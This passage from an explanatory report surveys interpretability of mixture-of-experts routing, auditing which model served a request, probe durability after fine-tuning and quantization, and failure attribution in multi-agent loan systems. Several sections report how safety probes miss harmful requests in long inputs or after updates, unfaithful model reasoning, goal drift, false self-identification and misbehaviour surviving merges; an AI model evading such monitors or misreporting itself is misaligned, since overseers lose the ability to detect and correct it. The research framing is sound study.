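They then studied whole experts instead of neurons. For each expert, a language model read the 20 passages in which the expert contributed most strongly and wrote a one-sentence label. A second model used the label to predict which passages the expert was active in. Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted cases that are right) with recall (the share of real cases that the prediction finds). One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, another responds to the administrative geography of Iran, and a third completes the rules of role-playing games.

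Lasy and colleagues reach a different view using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a short list of active "features" chosen from many thousands, each ideally standing for one concept. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, described them in words, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert that specialized in one subject would have all 20 features in one cluster. In the layer the researchers examined in gpt-oss-20b, experts averaged 11.3 clusters, and in OLMoE 10.8. Random assignment would give about 16.6, so an expert's features are more alike than chance would produce but still cover many subjects. One expert, for example, responded both to instructions in the C programming language and to herbs and spices.

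They offer two reasons why training might produce such odd pairings. First, topics that rarely appear together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Second, training penalizes uneven use of the experts, so when a batch of text covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts.

Their own method, RouterInterp, describes an expert by listing its many triggers instead of looking for one theme. The table gives average F1 scores for using a description to predict whether an expert was active.

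| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Herbst and colleagues' labels | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| RouterInterp | 0.492 | 0.602 |

RouterInterp performs best, but its score of 0.49 is still modest. In the gpt-oss-20b test, the expert was active in 15 per cent of the passages, and when a description predicted that it was active, the prediction was right a little less than half the time.

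### Do the two findings conflict?

The same labelling method scored above 0.8 in Herbst and colleagues' test and 0.3 to 0.4 in Lasy and colleagues' test, so much of the gap must come from the tests. Herbst and colleagues used ten active and ten inactive passages per expert, while Lasy and colleagues used 15 and 85. A label that catches 80 per cent of active passages and wrongly accepts 20 per cent of inactive ones would have an F1 score of 0.80 on the even mix but only 0.55 on the uneven one. Lasy and colleagues also note that the earlier test used the passages where the expert was most active, and that its scoring model accepted looser matches. They conclude that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

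Another problem with the probing result is that it reports the best expert out of many. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues trained probes on every layer of a dense model, and on every expert in every layer of a mixture-of-experts model, and kept the best. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, so its best probe is chosen from 1,024, while a dense model's is chosen from a few dozen at most. Suppose every probe is really 80 per cent accurate and each test uses 100 tokens. If the errors were independent and the best probe were chosen by its score on the same tests, luck alone would raise the top score to about 88 per cent with 32 probes and about 93 per cent with 1,000.

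Each probe on an expert also used only the tokens that the router had sent to that expert. If 95 per cent of those tokens are examples of the concept, a probe that always answers yes gets an F1 score of 0.97. Unless the researchers rebalanced the tokens after this filter, choosing the best expert would favour experts with such skewed tokens. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a first coarse filter, and they reasonably describe their figures as an upper bound. Such figures show that some expert has a clean neuron for LaTeX, but not that a typical expert does only one thing.

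Their other evidence does not depend on picking the best expert. They chose 30 OLMoE experts at random and wrote sentences to match each one's label, with a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that it should promote. In "the elephant in the room", for example, "the" is the trigger and "room" the target. In most cases the expert ranked among the top eight of its layer's 64 for its direct contribution to the target word. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so nearly any selected expert that promotes the target word at all will rank in the top eight. The router left the expert out 80 per cent of the time on control sentences, which were written for other experts, but it leaves the average expert out for 87.5 per cent of tokens anyway. The control sentences therefore add little to the support that the matched sentences give the labels.

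Lasy and colleagues' cluster count gives the twentieth most predictive feature the same weight as the first, so an expert with one main function and many minor ones would look like a generalist.

The two findings can both be largely true. An expert may handle dozens of unrelated concepts even if many of its neurons each respond to only one. Its output may also be strongest for one task and weaker for many others. An auditor who follows a loan file through the network mostly meets ordinary tokens, not the ones that produce the expert's strongest output, so the finding that experts handle many unrelated concepts is the better guide for an audit. A label such as "closes LaTeX brackets" might be accurate and still not explain why the expert handled the word "overdraft".

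### Changing the route on purpose

Labels and attributions describe what happened during a run. Researchers can also interfere with an expert and see whether the output changes, which is stronger evidence that the expert mattered. Ternovtsii and Bilak did this in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), using small, purpose-built models with about 80 million parameters and eight layers of 1,024 very simple experts. Each expert has a position in a shared space, and the router picks the ones closest to the token.

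For the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", switching off one expert cut the probability of the next word being "brain" from 15.6 to 3.9 per cent. Rewriting the output of an expert for place names nearly halved the probability of place names where they were relevant and had no effect on control prompts. When the researchers pushed the router towards an expert for words about time, such as "before" and "after", the median probability of such words rose by 321 per cent over 44 prompts.

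Blocking an expert gave mixed results. It reduced time words by 34 per cent and place words by 23 per cent, but had almost no effect on numbers or on linking words like "moreover", because the router rarely chose the experts for those two categories on the test prompts. Blocking a random expert had no effect either, but this is a weak comparison because a random one of 1,024 experts is rarely in use. Blocking a different expert that the router had chosen would have been a harder test.

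These experiments show that a single expert can matter to a particular output, at least in a small model, but they don't settle the dispute about specialisation. Each expert in these models reads one pattern and writes one pattern. Ternovtsii and Bilak call this design "monosemantic by construction", meaning that each expert has a single meaning. Yet when they inspected the words each expert promotes, they judged only 15 per cent of the experts to be clear specialists and 65 per cent to be moderately mixed.

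If the language model's weights were open, the bank could also switch off experts one at a time and see whether "refuse" turns into "approve". That would identify parts the refusal depended on, which the routing log does not. But the applicant would still get the number of an expert instead of a fact about her finances.

### Routers that choose between whole models

A router between complete models makes one choice per request instead of tens of thousands, so the record can be a single line. But people outside the company that runs the router may not get to see that record.

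Cost-saving routers come in two main forms. A predictive router uses the request alone to predict which model will be good enough. A cascade sends the request to a cheap model first, scores the answer with a separate program, and moves on to a more expensive model only if the score is too low. FrugalGPT, the early system that cut costs sharply, is a cascade. Someone may ask why a predictive router classified a request as easy, or why a cascade's scorer accepted the cheap model's answer. For a cascade, the log should include any answers the scorer rejected.

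ChatGPT brought this kind of routing to a mass audience in August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) described a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them based on conversation type, complexity, the need for tools and what the user had asked for. OpenAI called this "one unified system" and told users they no longer needed to pick the right model. According to the trade news site PPC Land, smaller versions took over once users reached their usage limits. The same question could therefore go to a different model depending on how much the user had already used ChatGPT.

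The following month, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. After complaints, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch applied message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Users who had chosen a model therefore had to ask whether they were still talking to it. OpenAI has since moved to newer models, so these rules describe ChatGPT as it was in 2025.

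When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that safeguards would automatically switch to a less capable model for certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying Claude Fable 5. Users got a notice when this happened for cybersecurity or biology requests, but not for requests about building frontier language models. Fortune (2026) quoted the system card, Anthropic's technical report on the model, which described the restriction on frontier-model requests as "not visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that this restriction would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

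Under the hidden restriction, Fable 5 still answered instead of another model, but with what the system card called "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness". A label naming the model that replied would have been accurate, but the user still would not have known that the answer was deliberately worse.

AI researchers objected, and Anthropic gave way within days. It told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would now "visibly fall back to Opus 4.8", an older and weaker model. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the company as also promising that users would see every switch and admitting that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Even visible switches caused problems for outside evaluators. Benchmark comparisons assume that one model answers every question, but *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reported that professional testers could not readily tell whether they were getting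 the full model or a lesser one under the same name.

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives the current rules for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Automatic checks screen every request. Flagged requests about biology, chemistry or frontier model development go to Opus 5, and those about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer from any model. In Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

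For business customers who reach the model through an API, the interface by which one program calls another, a switch takes place only if they set one up. Otherwise, a blocked request returns a stated reason for stopping and the code 200, which normally means success on the web. Anthropic told developers at launch to plan for this. If the bank's programmers didn't, their software might record a blocked request as a completed assessment. The checks also read uploaded files, so a document could trigger a block even if the bank's own instructions were harmless.

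### Testing which model replied

All of these disclosures depend on the provider's honesty. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out that a customer sends a model's name and gets text back, and nothing in the exchange proves that the named model wrote it. A provider can save money by substituting a smaller model without telling the customer, or a "quantized" copy that stores the same model's numbers less precisely. The bank's log might then correctly record a request to the fourth company's large model, although a different model scored the file.

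Asking a model to identify itself is unreliable. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models could usually name their family and developer but not their size or whether they were quantized. Other companies' models also generally claimed to be Meta's Llama when a hidden instruction told them to.

Statistical tests do better. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect many answers to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted copy of the model. They then compare the two collections with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

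MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are answers from the API, E is an average over pairs, and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. If the same model wrote both collections, answers match across them about as often as within them, and the total is close to zero. To judge whether a larger total could be due to chance, a program can shuffle the answers between the collections many times and count how often the shuffled total is at least as large.

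With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median 77.4 per cent chance of detecting quantized copies and copies with a hidden watermark. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per audit, and 11 failed. One was about as far from the genuine Llama model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Failure did not prove a swap, because the provider might have changed the model's settings or implemented them badly. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The researchers say they shared nothing with any of the providers before publication.)

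Cai and colleagues examined ways a provider could try to avoid detection. It can recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, or it can mix models. When a quantized copy answered a fifth of the requests, the same kind of test did no better than chance. Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each token works better, but many providers don't release them, and the auditor needs a copy of the genuine model to compare against.

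More recent tests cost less and are designed to detect mixing directly. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask a service to make trivial choices, such as picking a number. Different models tend to choose differently, so the pattern of answers can be used to identify the model. An audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five US cents. The method detected most swaps among 16 models and, in simulations, could estimate what share of requests went to a substitute. That estimate assumes the service swaps models at a constant rate, whatever the request.

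Honest providers can fail such tests too, because changing the system prompt or sampling settings also alters the answers. Miao and colleagues found that even small changes could do this for some models. The company TokenRhythm Technologies designed *API-TAIL* (2026) to distinguish the two cases by how the answers change. A new setting tends to shift all the answers a little, while occasional substitution leaves a few answers very unlike the advertised model's. The company reports that the method catches low rates of substitution without raising false alarms about honest providers. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes another case, in which a service's behaviour changes although the provider considers the model unchanged.

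Model substitution seems to be common among unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to leading models without regional restrictions. They found 17 of them in use across 187 academic papers. Of the 24 model services they tested from three of these sellers, 11 failed a fingerprint check. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through the official service and about 37 per cent through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a matching fingerprint supports a claim about which model replied but does not prove it. A regulated bank would presumably avoid such sellers, but one of its suppliers might use them.

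Even a perfect test of this kind would not help the applicant much, because it compares a service's behaviour with that of a reference over many requests, and her file was one request. If an audit found that a substitute handled a fifth of the traffic, nobody could tell from the word "refuse" whether her file was in that fifth. The test also can't show which model answered a particular request when a service openly routes between models. If the official version routes requests the same way, the two will match, and the auditor will have confirmed only the mixture.

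Settling a single case requires a record made at the time and a reason to trust it. Cai and colleagues favour trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that can certify which program and which model weights they are running. In their trial on one small model, using them cut the tokens processed per second by under 3 per cent when the system was busy and about 15 per cent when it handled a single request. The provider has to agree to install them, and the customer has to trust the chip maker.

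### What a route explains

Suppose the bank has such a record, and it shows that the applicant's file went to the large language model because part of her income came from abroad. Another applicant with the same salary and debts, all earned at home, went to the three voting models and got the loan. She complains that similar people got different decisions, and the route may explain why. The bank can check by running her file through the voting models, and through the language model several times in case its answer varies. If the voting models approve her and the language model keeps rejecting her, the choice of model made the difference, and the bank should be able to defend the rule that sent her file there. If both reject her, the route didn't affect the outcome, and mentioning it in the letter would only distract her.

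The bank can state its own rule about foreign income in one sentence, but a learned router's choice is harder to explain because it is itself the output of a model. In *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) tried to make this choice readable by giving each expert in a network a reference point and sending tokens to the experts whose points they most resemble. The resulting model predicted text almost as well as one with an ordinary router. An inspector can see how close a token was to each expert's point, and so why the router preferred one expert to another, but Ternovtsii and Bilak do not claim that this explains what the expert then computes.

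The same limit applies to the bank's router. The record shows the applicant which model processed her file and that the file went there because of her foreign income. It doesn't show whether that model refused her because it treated the foreign payslips as unreliable, got the exchange rate wrong or rated her debts as too high. To find out, the bank would have to explain the language model itself.

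## Do findings about a single model hold once it is part of a larger system?

Researchers usually study one model at a time. If the supplier of the bank's large language model has examined it closely, the bank may hope to reuse the results after connecting the model to other firms' agents. Whether it can do so depends on what the supplier concluded about the model.

These findings come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. They include the probes and sparse-autoencoder features that researchers used to study experts, as well as circuits and steering directions. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out a recognisable operation, such as copying a name from earlier in the text. A steering direction is a list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour.

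Each of these findings is about particular weights on a particular range of inputs. A linear probe, for example, computes w·x + b, where x is the list of activations at one layer. Researchers choose w and b so that the result is high when a property, such as a harmful request, is present in their examples and low when it is absent. They often measure success by AUC, the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything lower means the probe tends to rank examples backwards. Even a perfect AUC would not prove that the model uses the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) urges caution about what can be concluded from the mere presence of information in a network.

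Building a model into a larger system can change its weights, its inputs, what happens between its output and the final decision, and for how many steps its own outputs are fed back to it.

### Changed weights

Companies often fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) before they deploy it. A method called LoRA takes less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small add-on called an adapter. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models, froze the probes, and applied them to fine-tuned and quantized versions of the same models. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and prompts that were unsafe rather than merely unsafe-sounding. Across different layers and training samples, this gave 2,520 test cases.

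Quantization did little damage to the probes. Fewer than 4 per cent of the 840 cases lost 0.05 or more of AUC, and none fell below 0.70, the level below which Duan considers a probe unusable. After LoRA fine-tuning, 43 per cent lost at least 0.05 and 14 per cent became unusable. Probes for personal data were affected most, partly because some of the fine-tuning changed how the models handled such data. Many of the cases share a model and an adapter, so these percentages may not hold for other models.

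The updated models mostly retained the information, since new probes trained on them recovered a median 98 per cent of the lost AUC in the 42 cases that Duan checked. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a similar result for models fine-tuned against probes. Fresh probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost as well as before. The old probe fails because the property now lies along a slightly different direction.

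That makes repair possible. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new versions, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the mapped activations. This needed no new labels and repaired all 111 cases that required it. The standard was lenient, since recovering half of the lost performance counted as a repair, but the repaired probes for personal data scored about as well as they had originally. The bank could not do this itself, because it receives only text from its supplier and may not know that the model has been updated.

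Features found in one version of a model can also carry over to another. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. A sparse autoencoder trained on the base model worked about as well on the instruction-tuned version as one trained on that version, except in the deepest layer.

Quantization damaged features more than it damaged probes. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, kept an autoencoder fixed while rounding the weights of Google's Gemma-2-2B more and more coarsely. A feature counted as surviving if its activity on the same text correlated above 0.9 with its original activity. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

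| Bits per weight | Features that survived | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At seven bits, the model predicted text better than the original even though nearly a fifth of its features had changed noticeably. A supplier that checked only performance would have missed these changes. The six-bit figure makes the damage look greater than it was, because every feature that failed still had a correlation of at least 0.5 with the original.

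The two studies by Duan are compatible. The study on features used the simplest kind of rounding, while the study on probes mostly used methods designed to limit the damage from rounding. Probing is also an easier task, because a probe can still tell two groups apart when the activations are somewhat imprecise.

Steering directions transfer less completely. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) swapped directions that improve mathematical reasoning between base, instruction-tuned and mathematical versions of the same models. In five of the pairings, directions from another version gave 28 to 74 per cent of the gain that the model got from its own. Transfer can even work between models of different sizes if researchers first learn a map between their activations. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), a probe transferred this way from a small model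 to a larger one did about as well as one trained on the larger model. Transferred directions for changing the language of the reply worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

Merging also alters a model's weights, by averaging the changes from separately fine-tuned models. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) merged models that researchers had trained to give bad medical or financial advice, and that had also begun to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Merging a medical model with a financial one preserved 83 to 96 per cent of this broader misbehaviour, while merging a medical model in equal parts with a harmless adapter preserved at most 1 per cent.

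The broad misbehaviour also faded faster than the narrow kind. When the harmless adapter had a 40 per cent share of the merge, one medical model kept 37 per cent of its bad medical advice but only 10 per cent of its wider misbehaviour. Two findings about the same model can therefore hold to very different degrees after a merge. An auditor who knew that the original model misbehaved broadly, and tested the merged model only for that, might pass a model that still gave dangerous medical advice. Zhou and Rodolà measured behaviour, so their results do not show how well a probe would work after such a merge.

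### Inputs from other agents

A model's weights may stay the same while its inputs change. In the loan system, the language model might have been trained on whole files but now receive summaries and follow-up messages from other agents.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) looked for an internal sign that a model lacks the information to answer. Probes trained on one set of incomplete maths problems also worked on another set, with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.97. The researchers then built 423 conversations in which the user revealed one fact per turn, to test whether the same single-question probes could tell when the model had enough information. In the middle and later layers of three of the four models, the AUC was between 0.20 and 0.55. The probes were often worse than guessing, and in 74 to 98 per cent of conversations they signalled too early that the information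 was complete.

Probes trained on the conversations themselves did much better, scoring about 0.93. But a simple classifier that used only the words in the user's messages did just as well, so looking inside the model had no advantage for this purpose.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports a reversal. The Google DeepMind team trained a classifier on Gemma 3's activations to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. For each question, they subtracted the classifier's score for the false answer from its score for the true one, then summed the differences. The sum was positive at the start. After they replayed a conversation in which the model appears to make mystical claims about itself, the sum stayed positive for basic science questions but turned negative for questions about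 the topic of the conversation. The model's own accuracy on that topic fell from 78 per cent to zero.

A script from another model was enough to cause the reversal, so one agent in a chain might cause it in the next. But Lampinen and colleagues presented the script as if Gemma had spoken the lines itself, and science fiction stories, clearly framed as fiction, had a much weaker effect. The next model would receive the reading agent's summary as material to work on, so the summary may also have a weaker effect, as the stories did, though the experiment does not settle this. The experiment does show that steering is risky in long exchanges, because in some conversations the same steering had opposite effects at different points.

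Sometimes a finding fails to hold simply because the inputs are longer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes for cyberattack requests, trained on short prompts, did poorly on long ones. Averaging is one reason. Suppose a probe gives each of 20 harmful tokens a score of 5 and every other token −0.5, and flags a prompt if the average is above zero. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 0.6. In one of 10,000 tokens, it is about −0.49, so the probe misses the attack. The team got better results by using the highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging over all tokens. Google has since put such probes into use, although determined attackers can still evade them.

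Some frozen probes still work when the input changes. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested one that detects when a model has mixed up which items in a text go together. When the vocabulary or filler text was unfamiliar, or the amount of distracting material changed, the probe still predicted errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models. When two of these changes were combined, it still did so in five. A bank would need to test each probe on the kind of messages its own agents exchange.

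### A different path to the decision

A finding about a component can remain true but no longer explain the system's decision. Suppose researchers prove that one direction inside scoring model C controls its vote. If models A and B both refuse the applicant, steering C along that direction still changes its vote but has no effect on the loan decision.

Kramár and colleagues built a system with a similar property. A probe first scores each request. The system allows requests with low scores, blocks those with high scores, and sends the rest to a language model to judge. When the language model handled about 8 per cent of requests, the combination made fewer errors than either component alone, though the margin of uncertainty was wide. For the requests in between, the probe's score explains only why the system sent them to the language model. The team built the system to save money and improve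 accuracy, so their work illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how often it leads to wrong explanations.

An agent's behavior can also change over a long task, because its output at one step becomes part of its input at the next. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested did extremely well on single-turn tests, yet many drifted from their goals under the influence of text that had accumulated during a long task. It advises developers to monitor that text closely, because one agent may pass its drift on to another. Passing a single-turn test would therefore be weak evidence that the bank's checking agent would still pursue its goal in its hundredth exchange over a disputed file.

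### An agent that uses buttons that do not exist

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) applied most of these methods to one realistic failure. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, tasks on live websites and a list of the actions available on each page. About a third of the model's 2,071 actions were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that did not exist instead of clicking an available link marked "Shop".

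A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted these errors with an AUC of 0.80, before the model had written anything. At its best, steering along a probe's direction removed 85 per cent of the invalid actions but made 7 per cent of the valid ones invalid. If those rates held across all the actions, the share of invalid ones would fall from about 33 to 10 per cent. However, an action counted as valid if it was on the list, whether or not it helped with the task.

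These results did not explain why the model made the errors. When the researchers rewrote the list of actions as numbered text instead of JSON, a common data format, the probe performed much worse and steering lost much of its effect. The direction was apparently tied to the format as well as to the error. This is a serious weakness for a system built from several firms' parts, because a supplier might change a message format without thinking it mattered.

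The search for a circuit was less successful. Adjusting the components that seemed most involved fixed at most 8.9 per cent of the errors, which suggests that many components each contribute a little. The researchers also scrambled parts of the input and then restored the model's internal activity piece by piece. They found that the list of actions mattered far more than the task description, but not which property of the list caused the errors. In about half of the valid steps, scrambling the list did not change the model's choice, because the model had used the same page element earlier and could copy it from the record of its past actions. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text produced no features clearly connected to the errors.

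It was also difficult to compare a failed step with a nearly identical successful one. When the researchers deleted the valid action the agent had chosen, the agent produced an invalid one in only 38 per cent of cases. After that, the two runs were on different pages with different histories, so little could be compared.

The study covers one model and one type of error, and larger models may behave differently. It also involves a single agent, so the methods had problems even without a second agent. Much of the difficulty comes from long tasks in changing surroundings rather than from combining models.

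### Does explaining every action explain the failure?

Zhu and colleagues extend their argument about components to the steps of a long run. In their example, an agent's misperception at one step narrows its reasoning two steps after the mistake, affects its choice of tool after four steps, and causes a visible failure after seven. They argue that explaining each action separately does not explain the failed run.

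Taken literally, the claim is too strong. Write sₜ for everything the agent has before it at step t, and aₜ for its action. The run then follows two rules:

aₜ = π(sₜ) and sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ)

The first rule describes how the agent chooses, and the second describes how its surroundings respond. Someone who fully understood both could start at s₁ and work out the whole run, including the failure. If the agent or its surroundings behave randomly, the rules give probabilities, and a record can supply what happened.

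The same is true of the bank's earlier problem with blank income fields. Anyone who knew both companies' conventions could predict that the system would refuse every freelancer, but no one has access to both companies' explanations.

Zhu and colleagues are right about the explanations people have in practice. An attribution for the vote takes the recorded income of £2,400 as given. If the attribution is accurate only near that figure, it cannot predict how the models would have voted with the correct income. The usual methods also leave out F, the response of the surroundings, even though F made the web agent's runs so hard to compare.

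Small inaccuracies add up too. If the explanation of each step is right 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, all 20 explanations in a 20-step run will be right only about 36 per cent of the time. Even a complete and correct chain of explanations might be too long for anyone to use. So the argument shows that work remains to be done and that there is a practical limit on what human readers can use, but it does not establish a limit in principle. Finding which step caused a failure is a separate task, and people can sometimes do it without understanding any of the models.

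### When explanations of the parts add up

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to determine when explanations of a neural network's parts can be combined. It uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things compose, and separates a model's structure (its parts and how they connect) from what each part computes. Here, f is a part in the diagram of the structure, and ⟦f⟧ is the function that part computes.

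Their first condition is that two ways of explaining a part must agree:

I_S(f) = I_C(⟦f⟧)

Someone can explain a part of a system by its place in the structure or by studying its behaviour. If a diagram of a loan system labels a part "income check", but the part responds to the applicant's postcode, the two explanations differ and the label is wrong.

This condition alone allows useless explanations. "A mathematical function" is a true description of every part. The second condition therefore requires an explanation detailed enough for someone to rebuild the part from it:

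d(⟦f⟧, R(I_S(f))) ≤ ε for every part f

Here R turns the explanation back into a working function (the paper writes it as I_C*), d measures how far that function is from the real one, and ε is the error the user will accept. If the condition holds for every part, one can connect the rebuilt parts as in the original diagram and recover the behaviour of the whole. Many explanations may meet the condition, and Gauderis and colleagues would choose the shortest.

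In the loan file example, "The reading agent summarises documents" fails the second condition because nobody could derive the £2,400 figure from it. "The reading agent copies the monthly pay from the payslip, but misreads a blurred 3 as a 2" would pass if it were true. Combined with a similar account of the vote and the final check, we could use it to predict the refusal, and also to predict that the same applicant would be approved with a sharper scan.

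The guarantee is exact only when ε is zero. Suppose the account of each step is off by £1 and each later step can double any error passed to it. After ten steps, the total error could reach £1,023. The effect can be worse with a vote or a pass mark, where a difference of £1 may change "approve" to "refuse". For a reliable account of the whole, a designer would have to set ε with the rest of the system in mind.

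The choice of d matters just as much. Gauderis and colleagues let the user measure the error only on inputs of interest, such as ordinary data. That is sensible for a single model, but in a larger system it has the same problem as probes. An explanation that passes on the inputs a component used to receive may fail on the messages it receives after assembly. The condition has to hold for the new inputs, and for the new weights if those have changed.

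The proposal is theoretical, and extending it to agents would take more work. One could draw each step of each agent as a part and each message as a connection, and the framework allows parts with random behaviour. But the second condition would then require an explanation that lets someone reproduce what a large language model does, at least on loan files. The experiments with the web agent suggest that researchers are far from having such an explanation. More parts also mean more connections to describe, and Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that a diagram can become too large for a person to put back together.

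### Can people rely on the messages instead?

Unlike the parts of a network, agents send each other messages that people can read. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) builds a case for groups of agents on this advantage. Traditional interpretability tries to find units simple enough to understand. An agent is not simple, but a person can question it, test it, and examine its internal activity.

A message is much better evidence about the agent that receives it than about the agent that sent it. The scoring models had only the summary to go on, so they did act on its figure of £2,400. But the summary does not show why the reading agent wrote that figure, and a reason written beside it would be no more reliable than anything else the agent says about itself.

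Zhu and colleagues cite research from 2022 in which a model's persuasive written reasoning did not match what had produced its answer. They add that models can invent facts about themselves, and that an agent's answers depend on the order and wording of the questions, so two investigators may get different accounts. The 2022 research shows that stated reasoning can be unfaithful, but not how often this happens in current models. The newer experiments indirectly support the claim that it can be unfaithful. In the web study, a probe could often predict an invalid action before the agent had written a word, so any reasons written afterward might describe a choice that was already likely. Among the models that gave in to their scripted colleagues' wrong answers, traces of the original reasoning often remained inside the model although the written answer had changed.

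However, in the conversations that Kamiński and colleagues studied, the user's visible words were as good a guide to missing information as the model's internal activity. Reading the messages may be enough to establish what information was available, but to explain why an agent handled that information as it did, an investigator has to check the text against other evidence. *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes "mechanism cards" for this purpose. The cards, which are still at the research-agenda stage, would record causal evidence about the components, how information passes between agents, and predictions that others could test.

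*Conversable Complexity* describes a recent method, the natural-language autoencoder, that comes close to applying the rebuilding test to a model's own words. The method trains a model to describe its activations in text and then to recover the activations from that text. If the recovery fails, the description has left something out. Success is less conclusive, because the model might recover the right activations from wording that would mislead a human reader. The bank would still need to change whatever the description names, such as the blurred digit on the payslip, and see whether the reading agent then writes £3,400.

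## In a chain of agents, can we tell which one caused the failure?

Investigators can often name the agent that caused a failure, but they find the exact step much less often, and two reasonable definitions of "cause" can lead them to different agents. In this task, which researchers call failure attribution, investigators use a trace (the recorded sequence of inputs, messages, tool calls and outputs of one run) to identify which agent went wrong and when.

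### The earliest decisive error

Most research on the subject borrows its definition from Who&When, which in 2025 became the first benchmark for failure attribution in multi-agent systems. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, restate it as follows. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failed run into a success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later steps adjusting to the correction. In symbols, Z(τ) is 1 if run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and τ[i, t] is the run that would have followed if agent i had acted correctly at step t. The decisive errors of a failed run are

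D(τ) = {(i, t) : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ[i, t]) = 0}

If there are several, the annotator picks the earliest one and blames the agent that made it.

In the loan system, step 1 is the reading agent's summary, which contains the misread income, step 2 is the vote and step 3 is the final check. Suppose that correcting the income to £3,400 in the summary flips the vote and gets the applicant her loan. The summary then contains a decisive error. Changing "refuse" to "approve" at step 2 would also have got her the loan, but the vote is not a decisive error because the scoring models made no mistake with the figures they received. If steps without mistakes could count as decisive errors, an annotator could blame the last step of almost any run. But counting only mistakes means that somebody has to judge what each agent should have done.

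The Who&When dataset contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Experts annotated the logs by hand, which is slow, so researchers would like language models to do it. In the original tests, the best method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

### Blaming the agent that missed the mistake

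TraceElephant, the benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), instead defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent is explicitly assigned to catch a mistake, the run can still recover until that agent misses it. So when one agent invents a fact and a verifier overlooks it two steps later, the benchmark attributes the failure to the verifier.

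In the loan system, the result depends on what the bank told the checking agent to do. Suppose the bank adds an instruction to compare every summary with the payslips, and the agent opens the payslip, overlooks the £3,400 and clears the file as before.

| Checking agent's instructions | Agent at fault under the earliest-error rule | Agent at fault under Chen and colleagues' rule |
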